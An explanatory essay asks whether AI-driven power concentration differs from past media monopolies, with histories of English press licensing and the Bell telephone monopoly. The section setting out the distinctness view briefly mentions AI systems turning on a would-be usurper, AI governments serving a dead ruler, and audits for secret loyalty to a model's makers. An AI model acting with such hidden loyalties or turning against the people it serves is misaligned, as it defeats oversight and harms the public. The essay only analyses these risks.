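# Is AI-driven power concentration a different risk from past monopolies over media and communication?

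## What the question means and what the two views claim

AI-driven power concentration is the gathering of economic, political or military power in few hands through control of artificial intelligence. Researchers treat it as a distinct risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, groups it with the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and points in particular to those who own or have access to powerful systems.

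AI-driven power concentration covers a wide range of outcomes. At the mild end, a few firms earn large profits and influence what people read and buy. At the far end, a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future, an outcome the researcher Rose Hadshar describes in *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours profile for people choosing a career. The world is a long way from that outcome. Hadshar notes that no country today earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%.

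Printing, the telephone and broadcasting also gave great power to those who controlled them, and writers on AI disagree about how much we can learn from those cases. The distinctness view holds that AI could concentrate power through mechanisms that earlier communication monopolies lacked, so it needs its own analysis and remedies. The continuity view holds that AI repeats the pattern of those monopolies, and that societies can understand and counter it in the same ways. Part of the disagreement is about how developers make AI systems and how much it costs them.

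### How developers train a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Nearly all frontier models are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the model receives an example and makes a prediction (for a language model, usually of the next fragment of a text), and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that later predictions are slightly better. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights store what the model has learned.

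The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data from across the internet. They then pre-train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with further examples from a particular field, or by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. They then combine the model with other software to make a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window and web access. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

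A finished model is a very large file of weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it. Some developers keep the file private and let customers send requests to the model over the internet. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone may download, run and modify. Nobody can recall weights after publication, and users can remove safeguards from a published model more easily than from one on the developer's own servers.

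Publishing a model gives others the trained model, but not the chips, data or staff needed to train the next one. A trailing developer can save some of that expense through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. But distillation depends on a model that already exists, so on its own it does not advance the state of the art.

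Training a model is so expensive because of the amount of calculation it takes, known as training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that if every person on Earth did one of the calculations each second, training a frontier model would take about 400 million years. It also estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Those figures cover only the final version. AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and models they never release.

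A single query uses far less energy than training a model. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) puts the median energy for one query to a very large model at 0.31 watt-hours, and at 3.91 watt-hours for queries that make a model reason at length. Grok 4's training energy equals that of about one trillion queries of the first kind or 80 billion of the second. These counts are accurate only to an order of magnitude because the estimates concern different models. Training uses more energy because it repeats the cycle of guess and correction over an immense dataset, whereas a query passes one request through weights that no longer change.

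Popular models answer so many queries that serving them uses more energy than training them. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites earlier research which found that this is the case for most organisations. A company that wants hundreds of millions of users therefore needs data centres as well as a model. The best answers are also getting more expensive. The price of a given quantity of text from a model has generally fallen, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running frontier models on standard tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the last gains in performance take much more computation per answer. If this continues, only those with large budgets may be able to afford the best models.

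### Producing content and building the technology

The question "who can originate?" has two meanings, and much of the argument about AI and earlier media shifts between them. It can mean who can produce content, such as a pamphlet, a programme or a generated text. It can also mean who can build the technology that gives people a new ability to produce content.

In May 2026 the journalist Jerusalem Demsas argued in The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* that AI is a centralising technology. The internet, smartphones and social media let many more people produce information by making it cheap to produce, but AI, she writes, is "centralizing who can produce it". Her evidence is that ChatGPT has roughly 900 million weekly users, that only the largest companies and states can afford the hardware for a frontier model, and that the leading developers share much of their training data and recruit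 from the same few thousand researchers.

The sentence is wrong if read literally as a claim about content, because a person with a chatbot can produce a leaflet, a song or a legal letter for almost nothing. Demsas concedes in a footnote that billions of people may use a handful of AIs for divergent ends, and that anyone can get a model to argue for or against any position. But she argues that divergent outputs do not make production decentralised. The printing press also gave rise to wildly divergent content, and gatekeeping institutions still oversaw it. In another footnote she adds that older models now run on a single workstation, but that training them is a different question.

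The footnote makes the claim defensible by changing what "produce" refers to, so the comparison with social media has to change too. Demsas compares the people who post on social media with the companies that train models, but a fair comparison would stay within one column of this table.

| Technology | Building it | Using it to produce content |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Setting up a press, with type and workmen | Writing a pamphlet |
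| Telephone | Laying lines and running exchanges | Making a call |
| Broadcasting | Running a transmitter | Making a programme |
| Web search | Indexing and ranking the web | Publishing a page |
| Frontier AI | Training a model | Prompting a model |

Comparing the use of one technology with building or running another can make AI look either very open or uniquely closed. Prompting a model is far easier than running a licensed press, but training one is far harder than writing a blog. Ethan Zuckerman makes a closer comparison in Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* (November 2026), where he observes that students could build Facebook in a college dorm, while building a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions. This comparison is still slightly uneven, since Facebook's founders relied on networks that other companies had laid at great expense, and a student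 today can likewise build an application on somebody else's model.

One remaining difference is that a model composes sentences, whereas a press adds nothing to the wording of a pamphlet. The model's developer influences the content through post-training, which affects which sources the model relies on and how it hedges. This influence does not always have the intended effect. Musk has tried to move Grok's answers to the right, but Demsas cites an analysis in which Grok 4 still scored as left-leaning.

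### The distinctness view

Hadshar's profile is one of the fuller statements of the case that AI is different. Its argument comes down to four premises:

1. Few organisations can build the best systems, because development costs so much. Access may be narrower still, since companies already use some models that they have not released to the public.
2. A lead may compound. If AI systems take over AI research, the developer who gets there first could pull away from rivals.
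3. AI can replace the people whose cooperation power has needed until now, from office staff to soldiers.
4. The result may be hard to reverse. Strikes and uprisings have little effect where machines do the economic and military work, a government of AI systems could go on serving a dead ruler's wishes, and a single world power would face no foreign rival.

From these Hadshar concludes that AI could bring a concentration of power without precedent, and that it deserves separate work.

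Both views accept that few can afford to build the technology, just as few could afford to build a national telephone network. The argument that AI poses a new kind of risk rests on its replacing people. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of notes that develops the researcher Nora Ammann's ideas, argues that power is now limited by formal checks such as law and elections, by the distribution of money and armed force among many actors, and by softer checks such as access to information. These limits all partly work among actors of roughly human ability. An actor with a vast AI workforce might become too powerful for them to restrain, and the loss of one check would make the others easier to remove.

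Hadshar acknowledges several reasons why this might not happen. AI's abilities in research or persuasion may have a low ceiling. Self-improvement may stall and let slower developers catch up, or progress may shift from expensive pre-training to more accessible methods and give more people equally strong models. Governments, voters and the press will resist newcomers if they can see what is happening, and a would-be usurper may hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn on him. The timing is also very uncertain. In a survey that Hadshar cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for the full automation of all occupations, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, so the 69-year gap suggests that the respondents had no settled view.

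*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration of power alone does not establish lasting disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such an outcome must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Hadshar offers an explanation, but it depends on a degree of automation that nobody has yet seen.

### The continuity view

Set out in the same form, the case for continuity runs as follows:

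1. Earlier media also shut newcomers out, by licence, by patent or by the sheer size of an existing network.
2. The closure looked permanent to many of the people who lived under it.
3. Law or new technology ended it nonetheless.
4. AI markets have the familiar features of these older ones, so their closure should end in the same way, and sooner if governments use the tools that worked before.

The legal scholar Tim Wu calls the alternation of open and closed media the Cycle. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) offers a milder version in one of its three interpretations, which treats AI as the fourth wave of computing after the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. In each wave, access spread fastest among users, while economies of scale kept production and research concentrated. Open-source communities were a lasting counterweight to this concentration.

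Michael Khoo (2026), in *The 6 Phases of the Death of the Open Internet*, traces how a few companies came to control a medium that Tim Berners-Lee and CERN had released royalty-free. Thousands of independent providers competed to connect American homes in the late 1990s, but a few large ones dominated by the mid-2000s. Search engines and social networks then placed themselves between publishers and readers, and in 2007 regulators let Google buy DoubleClick, the largest company in advertising technology. Khoo's history supports the claim that closure is an old pattern that can be explained without AI. It gives less support to the claim that closure ends, because on his account the internet's has not.

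Earlier monopolies fell because outsiders, such as courts, legislatures and inventors with rival devices, could still act. To infer that AI-driven concentrations of power will end too, a defender of continuity must also assume that such outsiders will stay independent and strong. Hadshar doubts this, so the two sides can agree on every historical fact and still disagree about the future.

The continuity view has a second form, in which AI extends the power of companies that already had it rather than creating a new monopoly. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, takes this position in *Artificial Power* (2025). Around 2012 it became clear that more data and computing power would improve existing algorithms, and the firms that already owned both moved quickly to hire the talent as well. In 2023 new challengers seemed ready to disrupt the market.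 Two years later AI Now counted among the key players Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI (backed by Microsoft) and Anthropic (backed by Amazon and Google). These companies are all American, and the list leaves out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose language models the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names alongside American ones. AI Now also accepts that some things have changed, writing that AI "introduces new dynamics and accelerants".

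Zuckerman makes a similar argument by comparing AI companies with the railways. From 1870 to 1890 the United States spent 2.24% of GDP a year on its railroads. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American spending on data centres for AI will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year. Some observers think this estimate is too high because it exceeds the figures from the companies commissioning the data centres. Railway owners decided which land would be valuable by choosing where to put track and stations. Zuckerman fears that AI companies could bias answers towards their political and economic partners with as much effect and less visibility. The industrialists of the railway era formed trusts, which let them charge monopoly prices. They bribed politicians to ignore this, and reform came decades later.

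So far this fits the continuity view. But Zuckerman also reports that for the investment to pay off, AI revenue would have to reach $3.5 trillion in 2032, about 8.8% of American GDP. He sees only one way to get there, which is for AI to capture a large part of what companies now spend on labour. Railways replaced wagon drivers but few other workers. The revenue needed to justify the investment therefore leads back to Hadshar's premise about AI replacing people.

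### Four senses of "distinct"

Writers who call the AI case distinct may mean that it differs in mechanism, degree, reversibility or remedy. It could differ in one of these ways without differing in the others.

AI would differ in mechanism if it gave its owners a route to power that earlier monopolists did not have, such as replacing workers and soldiers. Piergiuseppe Fortunato, an economist at the UN Conference on Trade and Development, proposes another route in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026). He argues that dominant firms of the industrial age had economic influence but left the authority to set market rules largely in public hands, whereas firms that control AI models gain a role in governing as those models enter finance, health care and public administration. He probably draws the contrast too sharply, since the railway trusts in Zuckerman's account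 bought political protection and a private company policed the English printing trade.

Fortunato also claims a difference in degree, a concentration "not comparable to anything seen in earlier technological eras". That difference is at least partly measurable. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the AI build-out takes about 1.6 times the share of GDP that the railways took, which is larger but of the same order of magnitude.

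Whether AI concentrates power in a new way is a separate question from whether the result can be reversed. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, argues that AI can corrode liberal democracy just by amplifying existing trends, above all the concentration of capital, without any malicious actor or malfunction. Yet he thinks the resulting shift could be irreversible. Conversely, AI could offer a wholly new way of gaining power that lasts only until a competitor publishes comparable model weights.

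The practical question is which remedies to use. AI Now points to the antitrust cases against Google and Meta, and American governments have used antitrust law since the age of the trusts. Some of Hadshar's proposals, such as wider access to the best systems and stronger protection for whistleblowers, would also be familiar to past regulators. Others have no counterpart in telephone or broadcasting law, such as training AI systems to obey the law or auditing them for secret loyalty to their makers. She also warns that government oversight, a familiar remedy, may work differently with AI, because oversight that stops a company from seizing power could make it easier for officials to seize it themselves.

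### Five questions for the cases

General argument cannot settle which of these differences are real. Five questions make it possible to set a licensed printer or a telephone company beside a present-day AI developer:

1. Who could build the technology? The comparison is between builders, and leaves aside who could write a pamphlet, place a call or prompt a model.
2. How long did the leader's advantage last? For AI one can measure the lag, the time between a leader reaching a level of capability and a given follower reaching it. A short lag does not exclude lock-in, a state in which newcomers cannot displace a leader even when they have a comparable or better product.
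3. What ended the advantage? It may have been a statute, a court, a rival invention or a political collapse, and in some cases nothing has ended it yet. The answer bears on reversibility and on remedy.
4. What did control make possible? Power to set a price, to suppress a book and to carry out work without employees are very different things to hold.
5. How many people had to cooperate? Printers, operators, editors and officials could refuse, leak or leave, and a monopolist who needed thousands of them had reason to keep them willing. If AI has a mechanism of its own, it should appear here, as a fall in the number of people whose refusal could still stop the person in charge.

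## How licences controlled printing in England, 1557–1695

Most accounts of printing describe it as a technology that spread power. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by the mid-1450s, and by 1500 more than 200 European towns had a press. *Charting the “Rise of the West”* (Buringh and van Zanden, 2009) estimates that Western Europe produced about 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century. Output had been rising long before Gutenberg, by about 1% a year on average over thirteen centuries. The paper suggests that the growth after 1450 was probably due to higher literacy and lower prices. It is unclear how far prices fell, because the early figures are "too sparse to be meaningful" (AI Impacts, *Historic trends in book production*).

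*The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), by the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, is the best-known account of the consequences of printing. She argued that print mattered as much for its identical copies as for its low cost. Scholars in distant cities could discuss the same page, printers could correct errors in the next edition, and a text that existed in hundreds of copies was hard to lose or suppress. She linked these changes to the Reformation and the rise of modern science. Her argument is about Europe as a whole, where a printer who was unwelcome in one state could move to another, but within a single kingdom the government could decide who was allowed to own a press.

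William Caxton set up a press in England in 1476, and in 1484 Parliament passed an Act to encourage printing. The Reformation changed the Crown's attitude. Henry VIII's *Proclamation against Erroneous Books* of 1530 banned English books printed abroad and required a bishop's approval for new books on Scripture. According to *world book heritage 39a press control* (2020), a set of notes on book history, London's economic dominance had already squeezed out provincial printers in the 1520s, decades before the law excluded them.

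### The charter of 1557

The Stationers' Company, a London guild of booksellers, bookbinders and others in the book trades, obtained a royal charter from Mary I in 1557. *Expiration of the Licensing Act*, from UWM Libraries Special Collections, gives its membership that year as 97. After that, only members of the Company and holders of a Crown licence could print for sale in England. The Company's wardens could search the premises of any printer, binder or bookseller "as often as they please", as translated in *The History and Antiquities of London, Westminster, Southwark, and Parts Adjacent*.

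A member of the Stationers' Company who wanted to print a book got the wardens' permission and entered the title in the Company's register. The entry gave him the sole right to print that book, with no time limit. Approval of the contents was separate and came from a bishop or other official. Monarchs also gave favoured individuals patents on whole classes of books, such as almanacs or law books.

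Historians disagree about whether Mary created the monopoly in order to censor. The charter's preamble contains a complaint about seditious and heretical books, and the Stationers' Company, which still exists, describes the charter as a way to control a "potentially subversive new technology". The legal scholar Ronan Deazley doubts that censorship was its main purpose (*Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, 2008). Only a year later, Mary had to issue another proclamation against books that people were smuggling in or printing in secret. The Protestant Elizabeth I then confirmed the charter with its commitment to Catholic doctrine intact, which would be odd if she saw it as a tool of religious censorship. Of some 1,600 titles in the register between 1557 and 1571, only about fifty had an official licence.

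Elizabeth relied more on proclamations against particular books and on treason law. From 1581 a person could be hanged for printing an incitement to rebellion. On Deazley's reading, the Stationers had a commercial monopoly that suited the Crown, and the Crown did most of the censoring itself.

### Fewer presses, fewer printers

Decrees of the Star Chamber, a court of royal councillors and judges, brought the two interests closer together. *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1566* (Deazley, 2008) identifies the 1566 decree as the first explicit link between the Company's property and the state's control of opinion. The decree let the wardens open packages of books at the ports, and offenders faced three months in prison and a lifetime ban from printing.

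The greatest threat to the monopoly came from inside the trade. In 1577 London had nearly 200 printers, but no more than ten stationers held the rights to the most profitable books. Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (2008) describes the rebellion that followed, led by John Wolfe. Wolfe had left a London apprenticeship after seven of its ten years and studied printing in Germany and Italy. He and his allies reprinted the patented books and claimed that anyone had the right to print any lawful book. The authorities imprisoned him in 1582. The following year he admitted his error, and in return the Company made him a member and gave him a share in the patent that his former master, John Day, held on a popular spelling book and catechism.

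In February 1586 another printer, Robert Bourne, asked for a common-law court to decide whether the Queen's patents were valid, but he never got a ruling. In May the patent holders told the Privy Council that heresy and treason would spread if every man could print, but not if only "knowne men" could. Seven weeks later the Star Chamber issued a decree that served both the patent holders and the government. It confined printing to London, apart from one press each at Oxford and Cambridge, and required owners to register every press with the Company. Nobody could use a press set up in the previous six months until the number of printers had fallen to a level the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London thought suitable. Wardens could seize illegal presses and have them sawn up or smashed at a forge.

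The decree of 1637, reproduced in Rushworth's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, went further. The court named twenty master printers and allowed no others except the King's and the universities' printers. Each of the twenty could keep two presses, or three if he had held one of the Company's two highest offices, which limited the London trade to between 40 and 60 presses. Each also had to post a £300 bond against printing unlicensed books. Anyone else who set up a press faced the pillory and a whipping through the City.

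### Why exclusion needed force

These rules were so detailed because printing was easy to copy. A carpenter could build the frame of a press, a smith could make the ironwork, and a man could learn the craft abroad, as Wolfe had. The 1637 decree therefore also covered suppliers. Joiners, smiths and type founders had to tell the Company whom they were working for before they made any part of a press or cast any type. The court licensed only four type founders in the country, perhaps because type was harder to make than a wooden frame and so easier to control.

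The court also blamed much illegal printing on journeymen, qualified printers who worked for wages, because those without regular work could earn money at a secret press. It ordered every master to employ a journeyman if the Company offered him one, even if he had no work for the man. A journeyman who refused the job could go to prison.

People evaded the controls throughout. Mary complained about secret printing in 1558, and the decree of 1637 and the Licensing Act of 1662 repeated the complaint and gave officials powers to search for "printing in corners". The controls could not reach foreign printers. The historian Cyndia Clegg, cited in Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (2008), estimates that foreign presses produced an average of 31 titles a year for English readers in the five years before 1621. The number rose to 59 in 1621, when the public was eager for news of war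 on the Continent. The Stationers lobbied for a proclamation against such imports, and James I issued it in 1623.

Many London printers also ignored the register. The bibliographer W. W. Greg estimated that only 60 to 70 per cent of London books were properly entered between 1576 and 1640. Clegg estimates that fewer than 1 per cent of the books printed between 1603 and 1625 prompted the authorities to try to suppress them or punish their makers. That figure could be low because the controls were light, or because printers avoided work likely to get them whipped.

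The system collapsed in July 1641, when Parliament, in conflict with Charles I, abolished the court behind it, the Star Chamber, along with the High Commission, the church court that shared its work. Printers were comparatively free for a short time, but Parliament soon wanted control for itself and passed new printing laws in 1643, 1647 and 1649. A later act, reproduced by British History Online, again had the Stationers help police unlicensed books. The Company, which had helped a Catholic queen, a Protestant queen and the Stuart kings, now worked for the republic that had executed Charles I.

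### The Licensing Act and its lapse

After the monarchy returned, Charles II told Parliament that excessive liberty of the press had helped cause the rebellion. The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* restored most of the 1637 rules. It again set the number of master printers at twenty, but let existing masters continue until deaths and departures brought the total down. Whipping was no longer the stated punishment for an illegal press, though judges could still impose corporal punishment short of death or maiming. The Act was to last two years, but Parliament renewed it in 1664 and again, for a much longer term, in 1665.

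For a while the government had a near-monopoly on printed news through the *London Gazette*, founded in 1665 as the *Oxford Gazette*, which Masao Shibata (芝田正夫) describes in *１６７９年の特許検閲法失効とイギリス新聞* as almost the only newspaper of the period. The government depended on the printers and booksellers of the Stationers' Company, but Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) reports that Roger L'Estrange, the official in charge of the press from 1663, believed they were undermining the controls. The Licensing Act lapsed from 1679 to 1685, and in 1680 Charles II tried to make up for its absence with a proclamation against unlicensed newsbooks.

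The Commons refused to renew the Act in 1695, ten years after its revival. The Lords put it back into the bill, and on 17 April the Commons approved eighteen reasons for rejecting it, recorded in British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*. The Commons argued that the Act had failed to stop seditious books, which the ordinary courts could punish anyway. They said the Stationers charged scholars extravagant prices for bad editions of classical authors and kept better foreign editions out. They also objected that trained printers could not practise their trade, that a smith could be fined for making part of a press without knowing what the iron was for, and that officials could search private houses by day or night. The Lords gave way the next day, and the Act expired in May.

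Many of these complaints came from the philosopher John Locke, a close friend of Edward Clarke, the MP who presented the reasons. In his own notes on the Act, Locke wrote that a man should be as free to print as to speak, and should answer to the law for either. Free Speech History's *1695* quotes this passage, but sees his main objections as the Stationers' monopoly and the searches. The Commons left out the principle that people should be free to print. The Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay, quoted by Kazan, wrote that they said "not a word" about whether unlicensed printing was a blessing or a curse. Their fifteenth reason comes closest. It objects that the Act banned "offensive" books without defining them, which left the meaning to whoever held power.

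Printers were soon working in Birmingham, Chester and Salisbury. The Stationers campaigned for new protection, and in 1710 Parliament passed the Statute of Anne, which replaced the Company's private system of rights with statutory copyright. An author or printer could still go to prison for sedition, but only after publication.

### Innis's monopolies of knowledge

The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis had a general theory of how such control ends. He held that each dominant medium gives the people best placed to use it what he called a monopoly of knowledge. In ancient Egypt, royal power rested partly on stone and hieroglyphs until papyrus, which was lighter and easier to write on, began to compete with them. People at the edges of a society tend to develop such alternatives because people at the centre control the established medium. In one of his examples, as summarised by media-studies.ca,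 writing in everyday languages on paper challenged the medieval Church's Latin texts on parchment.

Innis's theory explains Henry VIII's alarm in 1530 better than it explains the events of 1695. English Bibles from foreign presses challenged, from the margins, a church that controlled Latin learning. But the Stationers' monopoly was over print, the new medium, and no newer medium displaced it. As Innis would expect, its challengers came from the margins. They were unprivileged printers, operators of secret presses and exporters in the Netherlands, but they used the same kind of press as the Stationers, and they weakened the monopoly without ending it. Parliament ended the controls twice, once by abolishing a court and once by declining to renew a statute.

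### A monopoly made by law

The controls lasted 138 years, from the charter to the final lapse, with interruptions after 1641 and 1679. This was full lock-in, because Wolfe was able to print the same books as the patent holders and still had to join them. For the continuity view, the case shows that a medium can stay closed for generations, through civil war and changes of dynasty, and still be opened by an ordinary vote. MPs could do this because they did not depend on the Stationers, and because the Act's time limit meant they only had to refuse renewal.

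One argument for treating AI as a different risk is that the law kept printing, a cheap and familiar technology, in few hands, so repeal was enough to let new printers in. Frontier AI developers need no such law, because the cost of training keeps most rivals out. The contrast is not complete, because London's printing trade had begun to drive out provincial printers before any statute did. Still, a seventeenth-century government that wanted to limit the number of printers to twenty had to keep searching for others.

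The licensing system also depended on the cooperation of many people. Wardens, constables and customs officers had to carry out the searches, smiths and carpenters had to report their customers, and journeymen had to stay away from secret presses. Control of the press let the Crown suppress books and the Stationers raise prices, but it did not reduce their need for labour. The masters had to employ men they had no use for, while Hadshar fears the reverse, that the owners of AI will be able to do without workers.

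## How the Bell telephone monopoly was held and broken

The American telephone monopoly also began with a legal privilege, but unlike the Stationers' monopoly, it recovered after the privilege ended. Alexander Graham Bell obtained his two fundamental telephone patents in 1876 and 1877. In 1879, the telegraph company Western Union agreed to keep to telegraphy and leave telephones to the Boston investors who owned the patents. *Telephomania* (2014), an essay on the first urban telephone companies, starts from this agreement. The investors' companies, later called the Bell System, had almost no competition until the patents expired (in March 1893 and January 1894, according to Mises Wire).

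### The independent companies

Bell had built exchanges in large cities and long-distance lines between them, but left much of the country without useful service. Mueller (1997) reports in *Universal Service* that in 1894 about 35% of all American telephones were within 300 miles of Boston. A small town on a long-distance line often had one public telephone, from which people could place calls but not receive them. Customers in the suburbs of Philadelphia waited an hour for a connection to the city.

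At least 1,074 commercial telephone companies opened between 1894 and 1898. The successful ones linked farms and market towns that Bell had ignored. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, a new company grew from 400 subscribers in mid-1896 to 2,300 at the end of 1897, about 1,000 more than Bell had there. Another in Detroit attracted 5,000 customers by charging half Bell's rate, but was nearly bankrupt three years later. By 1904, 60% of American towns with more than 5,000 people had competing exchanges.

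Estimates of the independents' share depend on how one counts the small companies that had agreed to connect their lines to Bell's. Mueller counts them with Bell, and by his figures the opposing networks had 2.28 million telephones in 1907, or 37% of the total, compared with Bell's 3.96 million. Purple Motes' *early U.S. telephone competition* puts the Bell System's own share at 50% at the start of 1908, down from 89% in January 1894. Bell's revenue per telephone fell by about half over that period, after inflation, probably because competition forced prices down.

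### Network effects

A telephone becomes more useful as more people join the same network, which economists call a network effect. Suppose seven people in a town have telephones with company A and three with company B, and the two companies' lines do not connect. A new customer can call seven people through A but only three through B. Even if B is cheaper and its lines are clearer, most new customers will choose A, and each one makes A more attractive to the next.

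The division also harms existing customers. A network of seven telephones can connect 21 different pairs of people (7 × 6 ÷ 2) and a network of three can connect 3, so the town has 24 possible pairs. A single network of ten would have 45. If the two companies connect their lines, customers of either can call everyone, and B can compete on price and quality.

In 1913 Portland, Oregon, had about 40,000 Bell telephones and 13,600 on the rival Home Company's network, and about 7,000 subscribers paid for both. The Hotel Oregon had Home telephones in its 400 rooms but Bell telephones only in the lobby and hallways, so guests had to leave their rooms to call a Bell subscriber. The hotel's two switchboards were in the same room. Home was willing to connect them, but Bell refused until the state's railroad commission ordered a connection at three and a half cents a call.

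Network effects had not stopped the independents in the 1890s, partly because most Americans had no telephone yet, so a new company could sign up people whom Bell had never served. Network effects protect a leader far better once most of the people worth calling have joined. Customers also cared about some connections much more than others, and a farmer who traded in the nearest town had little use for a line to New York. Mueller argues that the refusal to connect, which was mutual at first, sped up the spread of the telephone because each side raced to reach new places before the other.

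### How Bell regained control

In 1907 Theodore Vail, president of Bell's parent company, American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), coined the slogan "one system, one policy, universal service". By universal service he meant a single network on which every user could call every other, rather than a telephone in every home. Bell bought competitors and offered connections to independents that did not compete with it directly, which drew them away from the opposing network.

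By 1913 AT&T faced lawsuits in almost every state, and the Postmaster General was calling for public ownership of long-distance lines. In December AT&T's vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the Attorney General promising that the company would sell its controlling stake in Western Union, stop buying competing exchanges, and open its long-distance lines to independent telephone companies.

Mueller considers the Kingsbury Commitment's offer on long-distance calls nearly worthless, although the independents celebrated the commitment as a victory. The offer excluded calls between exchanges within fifty miles of each other, and 95% of calls went no further than that. An independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay ten cents a call on top of the normal charge. Its customers could then call Bell's customers but not receive calls from them. Mueller found no evidence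 that any sizeable independent accepted these terms.

Bell's promise to stop buying competitors slowed it down for about four years. Bell still had an independent rival in 1,234 communities when it made the promise. But many users wanted one network, and voters, city councils and state regulators often supported mergers. Federal officials allowed Bell and the independents to swap territories, which gave each a local monopoly. The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 removed the remaining restrictions on purchases, and Sterling, Bernt and Weiss date the end of local competition to about that time.

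Mueller rejects the common explanation that Bell simply drove its rivals out of business. Large independents were still operating in 1913, and governments could have used antitrust law to keep them separate from Bell, but chose a regulated monopoly because they preferred a single network. This episode fits the continuity view poorly, because the public had opened the medium to competition and then helped to close it.

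### Bell Labs and the inventions it withheld

By 1956 AT&T controlled 85% of the facilities for local calls and 98% of those for long-distance calls. Its manufacturing company, Western Electric, made over 90% of the country's telecommunications equipment. Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones from other manufacturers. This ban on "foreign attachments" stood until 1968, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled against it in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked two-way radios to the telephone network.

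The income from this monopoly supported Bell Laboratories, founded in 1925. It is the closest precedent for a single company with an outsized share of the capacity to invent new technology. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that the laboratory employed 6,000 people in 1950. About a third of them were scientists and engineers, roughly 1% of all scientists and engineers in the United States. Its researchers invented the transistor and the solar cell and did the founding work of information theory. The company paid for basic science because nobody knew in advance which field would improve the telephone.

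Bell's managers also decided which of these inventions the public would get. In early 1935 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, had a machine in his office that answered his telephone and recorded messages on magnetic tape. Soon after he demonstrated it, AT&T ordered Bell Labs to stop all research on magnetic tape. Tim Wu, the legal scholar who named the Cycle, tells the story in Communications of the ACM.

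AT&T gave two reasons in its memoranda. It thought businessmen might stop using the telephone if a recording could undo a written contract. It also estimated that about two-thirds of calls were obscene, indecent or ethically dubious, and thought those callers would be afraid of being recorded. The historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the company's archives in the 1990s. Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, an extract from Wu's book, quotes Clark's conclusion that AT&T "actively discouraged its development and use by others".

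German engineers also developed magnetic tape, and it reached America after the Second World War despite AT&T's secrecy. Magnetic answering machines went on sale in the United States in 1953 but were not common until the 1980s. AT&T's control of the network probably delayed them more than its silence about Hickman's work did, since the machines were of little use to people who could not attach them to their telephone lines.

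Wu concludes that Bell Labs could never originate a technology that threatened Bell itself. He also cites Paul Baran, who spent years in the 1960s trying to interest AT&T in packet switching, the method the internet later used to send data. The sociologist Paul Starr, reviewing Wu's book for The American Prospect in 2011, replied that almost every major advance in telecommunications during the Bell monopoly came from the United States, and nearly all of those from Bell Labs. He also complained that Wu never compares Bell's record with that of other countries' telephone systems. Starr's point is a good answer to the charge that monopoly made Bell unproductive, but not to the charge that managers shelved technologies they feared.

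### The 1956 decree

The federal government sued in January 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied to keep the Bell System whole. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces without deciding who was right. Bell had to license its existing patents without charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, 1.3% of those in force in the country.

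Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to test whether a dominant company's patents hold back other inventors. A patent that builds on an earlier one has to cite it, so they used citations as a rough count of later inventions. They took 4,533 Bell patents that dated from before the lawsuit, when Bell could not have been planning for the decree. They then compared these with 70,180 patents from other owners, matched by year of publication, field of technology and number of citations before 1949. Their estimate is a difference between two differences:

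effect = (change in citations to Bell patents) − (change in citations to matched patents)

Bell's patents and the matched patents gained citations at the same rate until 1954. Bell's began to gain more in 1955, when a settlement was already expected. From 1955 to 1960, each Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17% more than the 0.115 expected from the matched patents. Young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations of Bell's patents by 32%, while everyone else increased theirs by only 6%.

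Citations to Bell's patents did not rise among four companies that gained nothing from the decree because they already shared patents with Bell, including General Electric and the radio company RCA. This suggests that the increase among other companies did not happen just because Bell's fields were promising in those years. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, a related paper on the same decree, puts the increase in citations at 7%.

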